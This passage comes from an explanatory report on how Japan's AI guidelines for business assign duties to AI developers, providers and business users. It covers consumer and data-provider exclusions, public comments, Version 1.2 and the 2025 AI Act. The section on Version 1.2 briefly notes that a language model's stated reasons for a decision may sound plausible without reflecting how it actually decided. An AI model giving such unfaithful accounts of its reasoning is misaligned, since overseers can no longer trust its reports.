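| Third party | Non-business user | no |
| Data provider | Data provider | no |

Non-business users are people who use AI outside business, and people who don't use it in business but benefit from it and sometimes suffer a loss. Data providers are the companies and individuals that supply data. Those who develop, provide or use AI hold that data and are responsible for it.

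The Japanese word for "user", 利用者, covered everyone from a cloud company to a child with a smart speaker in the 2019 guidelines, but in the 2024 guidelines AI利用者 means only a business. The English translation makes this clear by adding the word "business".

In the bank example, the software firm is both an AI developer and an AI provider. The bank is an AI business user for the credit score and probably an AI provider for its website chatbot. The loan applicant is a non-business user of both. The credit bureau is a data provider, a role the 2024 guidelines no longer address.

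Some cases do not follow the table. Under the 2019 guidelines, the enthusiast who trains a doorbell camera at home might have had to take as much care as a company, but is now a non-business user. The father with the smart speaker and his visitor had different roles in 2019. Both are now non-business users, and the 2024 guidelines are not addressed to them.

The fit is also imperfect for third parties. The loan applicant may benefit from the bank's AI, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot does not. A footnote in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026) defines "stakeholders" as everyone whom AI may affect, including third parties outside the non-business user category. The pedestrian seems to be one of these third parties. Under the safety principle, businesses should avoid harming any stakeholder, so the pedestrian is protected whether or not they count as a non-business user.

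### How the ministries chose the categories

The 2024 guidelines take the structure of their governance chapter from METI's 2022 governance guidelines, which METI wrote for "AI companies" with action goals and hypothetical examples. The 2022 guidelines were also not binding. METI's *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022) records that one respondent asked what a company would gain by following them. METI replied that binding rules across all sectors were not appropriate at that stage, but that companies still needed to keep AI risks at a level their stakeholders could accept.

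The skeleton draft of the merged guidelines, published in 2023, had five roles: those who develop algorithms, those who train AI, those who build it into systems and services, those who run services with it, and those who use it at work. The draft left open whether the first two roles needed to be separate, and whether the third and fourth did. It had no chapter for consumers, third parties or data providers.

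The software industry group BSA, whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, wanted fewer categories. Its *Recommendations on the Skeleton Draft of the New AI Business Operator Guidelines* (2023) proposed separating developers, who design or produce an AI system, from deployers, who use one, such as a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. The developer can describe the training data but usually does not know how a customer uses the system. The bank knows what data it collects, which staff oversee the system and whether people complain. BSA argued that each responsibility should go to the party best placed to meet it.

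The ministries merged both pairs, which left three roles: the developer, the provider and the business that uses the system. Keeping the provider separate suits supply chains in which one company trains a model, another turns it into a product and a third uses it. But it also makes the Japanese categories different from those used abroad.

### Objections to the exclusions

The ministries consulted the public on a draft in January and February 2024 and received 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. Their published replies show that several comments concerned people the guidelines left out.

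One commenter called it abnormal to exclude people who may suffer losses from AI. The ministries answered that the guidelines were for businesses, but promised in an added sentence to include what businesses need to do for non-business users. Their answer explains why consumers have no chapter of their own, but not why the ministries chose to write only for businesses when the 2019 guidelines had also included consumers.

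Other respondents, including Mitsubishi Electric, objected to how the draft treated data providers. One pointed out that it gave no reason for leaving them out, and asked about cases where an AI business user becomes a data provider. The ministries revised the passage to explain that data can come from many sources and that whoever receives or obtains it is responsible for handling it. They also promised to keep considering whether to cover data providers in later versions.

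This makes some sense, since nobody can give instructions to the unknown people who write web pages. It makes less sense for a credit bureau, which knows its records better than any buyer does. The 2024 guidelines drop the bureau's 2019 duties on data quality, so the software firm has to check the records itself or secure their quality by contract.

Google, the US Chamber of Commerce, the AI Governance Association and others objected to Japan's categories because international discussions used developers, deployers and users. They said that "AI business user" included some deployers, that the limits of "non-business user" were unclear, and that a classification unique to Japan could cause confusion. The ministries noted the comment for future revisions.

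### Duties under the new roles

The 2024 guidelines apply ten common principles to all three business roles, though businesses may take their resources into account. Proper utilization and data quality, which were separate principles in 2019, are now part of safety. Human dignity and autonomy come under a "human-centric" principle, and interoperability comes under innovation. Education and fair competition are new principles. The wording on manipulation is firmer. In 2019 businesses were to take measures against it, whereas now they should not develop, provide or use AI that is meant to manipulate people's decisions or emotions unfairly.

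AI providers check AI systems, connect them to other systems and supply them. They then either operate the system themselves or help the customer operate it. AI business users should use the system as the provider intends, keep it working normally, operate it where necessary and tell the provider about changes in the system's environment. So the 2024 guidelines still distinguish between operating a system and only using it, as the 2019 guidelines did, but the distinction no longer affects how much care a business should take.

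The ministries also divide some work that service providers and business users shared in 2019. A paper for the conference's meeting in March 2026 lists the extra points for each role, including these on safety and fairness:

| Principle | AI developer | AI provider | AI business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Train on suitable data; consider people, property and the environment; make proper use easier | Take measures against risks to people, property and the environment; supply the system in a way that supports proper use | Use the system properly, with safety in mind |
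| Fairness | Consider bias in the data and the model's algorithm | Consider bias in the system's design and data | Consider bias in input data and prompts |

The bank therefore no longer shares the duty to build a fairness criterion into the algorithm. The software firm deals with the algorithm, and the bank deals with the information it enters about applicants. This division is clearer, but someone still has to check the decisions that result from applying the algorithm to that information.

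Businesses also become responsible for people whom the guidelines do not address. An AI business user whose activities might affect non-business users should try to prevent unintended disadvantages for them and maximise their benefits. Under the transparency principle, all three roles should give stakeholders reasonable information, such as the fact that they use AI and what the system can and cannot do.

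The ministries replaced the 22 consumer notes of 2019 with a footnote warning non-business users that they may be harmed if they do not follow an AI business user's instructions and precautions. Another footnote refers consumers to the Consumer Affairs Agency's handbook on generative AI. The warning makes sense for a hotel guest using a robot, but a loan applicant receives no instructions about a credit score and cannot prevent an incorrect score by being careful. The ministries do not explain whether ignoring an instruction reduces what the business owes.

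### Version 1.2 and the limits of three roles

The ministries published Version 1.1 in March 2025 and Version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Version 1.2 was still the latest in August 2026, according to a newsletter from the law firm network One Asia Lawyers Group. MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) has the same three roles and the same exclusions.

Some experts had suggested reviewing whether the division of roles still matched reality. The ministries recorded this suggestion in their March 2026 paper, but decided only to clarify the roles. It had been unclear who was responsible for training a model further after its initial development. Version 1.2 assigns this "post-training", which includes fine-tuning a model for a particular use, to the AI developer. A provider that fine-tunes a model before supplying it is therefore also an AI developer. A contractor that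 only retrains a client's model was an AI service provider under the 2019 guidelines, but now appears to be an AI developer. A bank that retrains its credit-scoring model on its own loans is probably an AI developer too.

Other tasks went to the provider, including setting guardrails and connecting a model to outside documents that it uses when answering, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). But a member of METI's expert group pointed out that providers sometimes hire a developer to build the RAG system, and a member of MIC's group reported that many companies want to build their own because they do not fully trust their provider.

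Version 1.2 also covers AI agents, which it defines as AI systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously to reach a specific goal. Providers should limit an agent's permissions and the tools it can connect to, and build in a way for people to intervene. Business users should regularly check what the agent has done, and have a person make the decision when the output could cause serious harm. Developers should remember that a language model's stated reasons for a decision may sound plausible without describing how it reached that decision.

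The three roles are hardest to apply to AI agents. According to MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回） 議事概要* (2026), one member asked how periodic checks could deal with a system that changes its behaviour while running. A ministry official replied that the current division might give AI providers too much responsibility for agents. The ministries could separate out operation within the three roles or create a new "AI operator" role. The new role would restore a distinction that the conference drew in 2019.

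The group's chair, Hirano, was cautious about replacing the three roles. Businesses already worked with them, and the lawmakers behind Japan's 2025 AI Act had assumed them, so a change would affect the foundations of the country's AI governance. But Hirano accepted that the boundaries between the roles were blurring and that the group would have to study this. In METI's group, a member proposed looking more closely at which party could control each decision at the time it was made. Another raised the possibility of a Version 2.0 of the guidelines, mainly to align them with the new Act.

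### Who uses the guidelines

MIC surveys businesses about the guidelines. For the first survey, in October 2024, it sent a web form to members of three industry associations and hoped for about 50 replies, according to MIC's *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024). It chose associations whose members included relatively many AI developers, providers and business users.

In the following year's survey, 81% of respondents knew of the guidelines and 46% used them, mostly to write internal rules and analyse risks. Company-wide use rose from 19% to 35%. These figures probably overstate how widely Japanese businesses use the guidelines. MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026) records an official's explanation that awareness was higher because the survey went to IT industry bodies. The survey also let respondents decide what counted as "use". Local governments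 knew the guidelines less well.

The guidelines may be least helpful to AI business users, the largest of the three groups. One expert said they contained relatively little about these users, and recommended separate messages for managers, staff who use AI and departments such as legal affairs. The official agreed that some information was missing or vague. Members of METI's group also found the document too long and difficult for these businesses, and one suggested separate guidelines for them.

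Some businesses may not know that AI is involved. In an AI Governance Association survey with 47 valid responses, about 90% of companies could not tell whether their outside partners and suppliers used AI. Even a company with a clearly defined role cannot inform the people it serves about AI use it doesn't know about.

### The 2025 Act and civil liability

Japan's AI Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, sets out responsibilities for the national government, local governments, research institutions, businesses and citizens, but no penalties. Article 7 puts everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business into one group. They should try to use AI actively, and they must cooperate with government measures, whereas citizens need only try to cooperate.

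The government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted a guideline under the Act in December 2025. It has separate sections for research institutions and businesses, for national and local government, and for citizens, so it covers the people whom the ministries left out in 2024. Under the guideline, businesses should also keep in contact with data owners, and those with influential AI should look for ways to share the benefits with them. When the government consulted on an outline in November 2025, some respondents objected that it expected citizens to use AI competently before the state had explained the risks or passed adequate laws.

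According to One Asia Lawyers Group, METI's April 2026 guide to civil liability sorts cases primarily by how far a person is involved, rather than by the three roles. It distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that a person relies on or that replaces them. A credit score that a loan officer weighs against other evidence would presumably belong to the first category and an automatic refusal to the second, although the bank is an AI business user in both cases.

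The 2024 roles could still matter in court. At the March 2026 meeting, the expert Kozuka argued that developers who follow socially accepted steps should not count as negligent, and that the guidelines could describe those steps for developers and, to some extent, for providers. Hirano added that the Civil Code does not define negligence and that courts judge it by society's general rules, which the guidelines could help shape. MIC and METI plan to consider how to reflect the liability guide in later versions of the guidelines.
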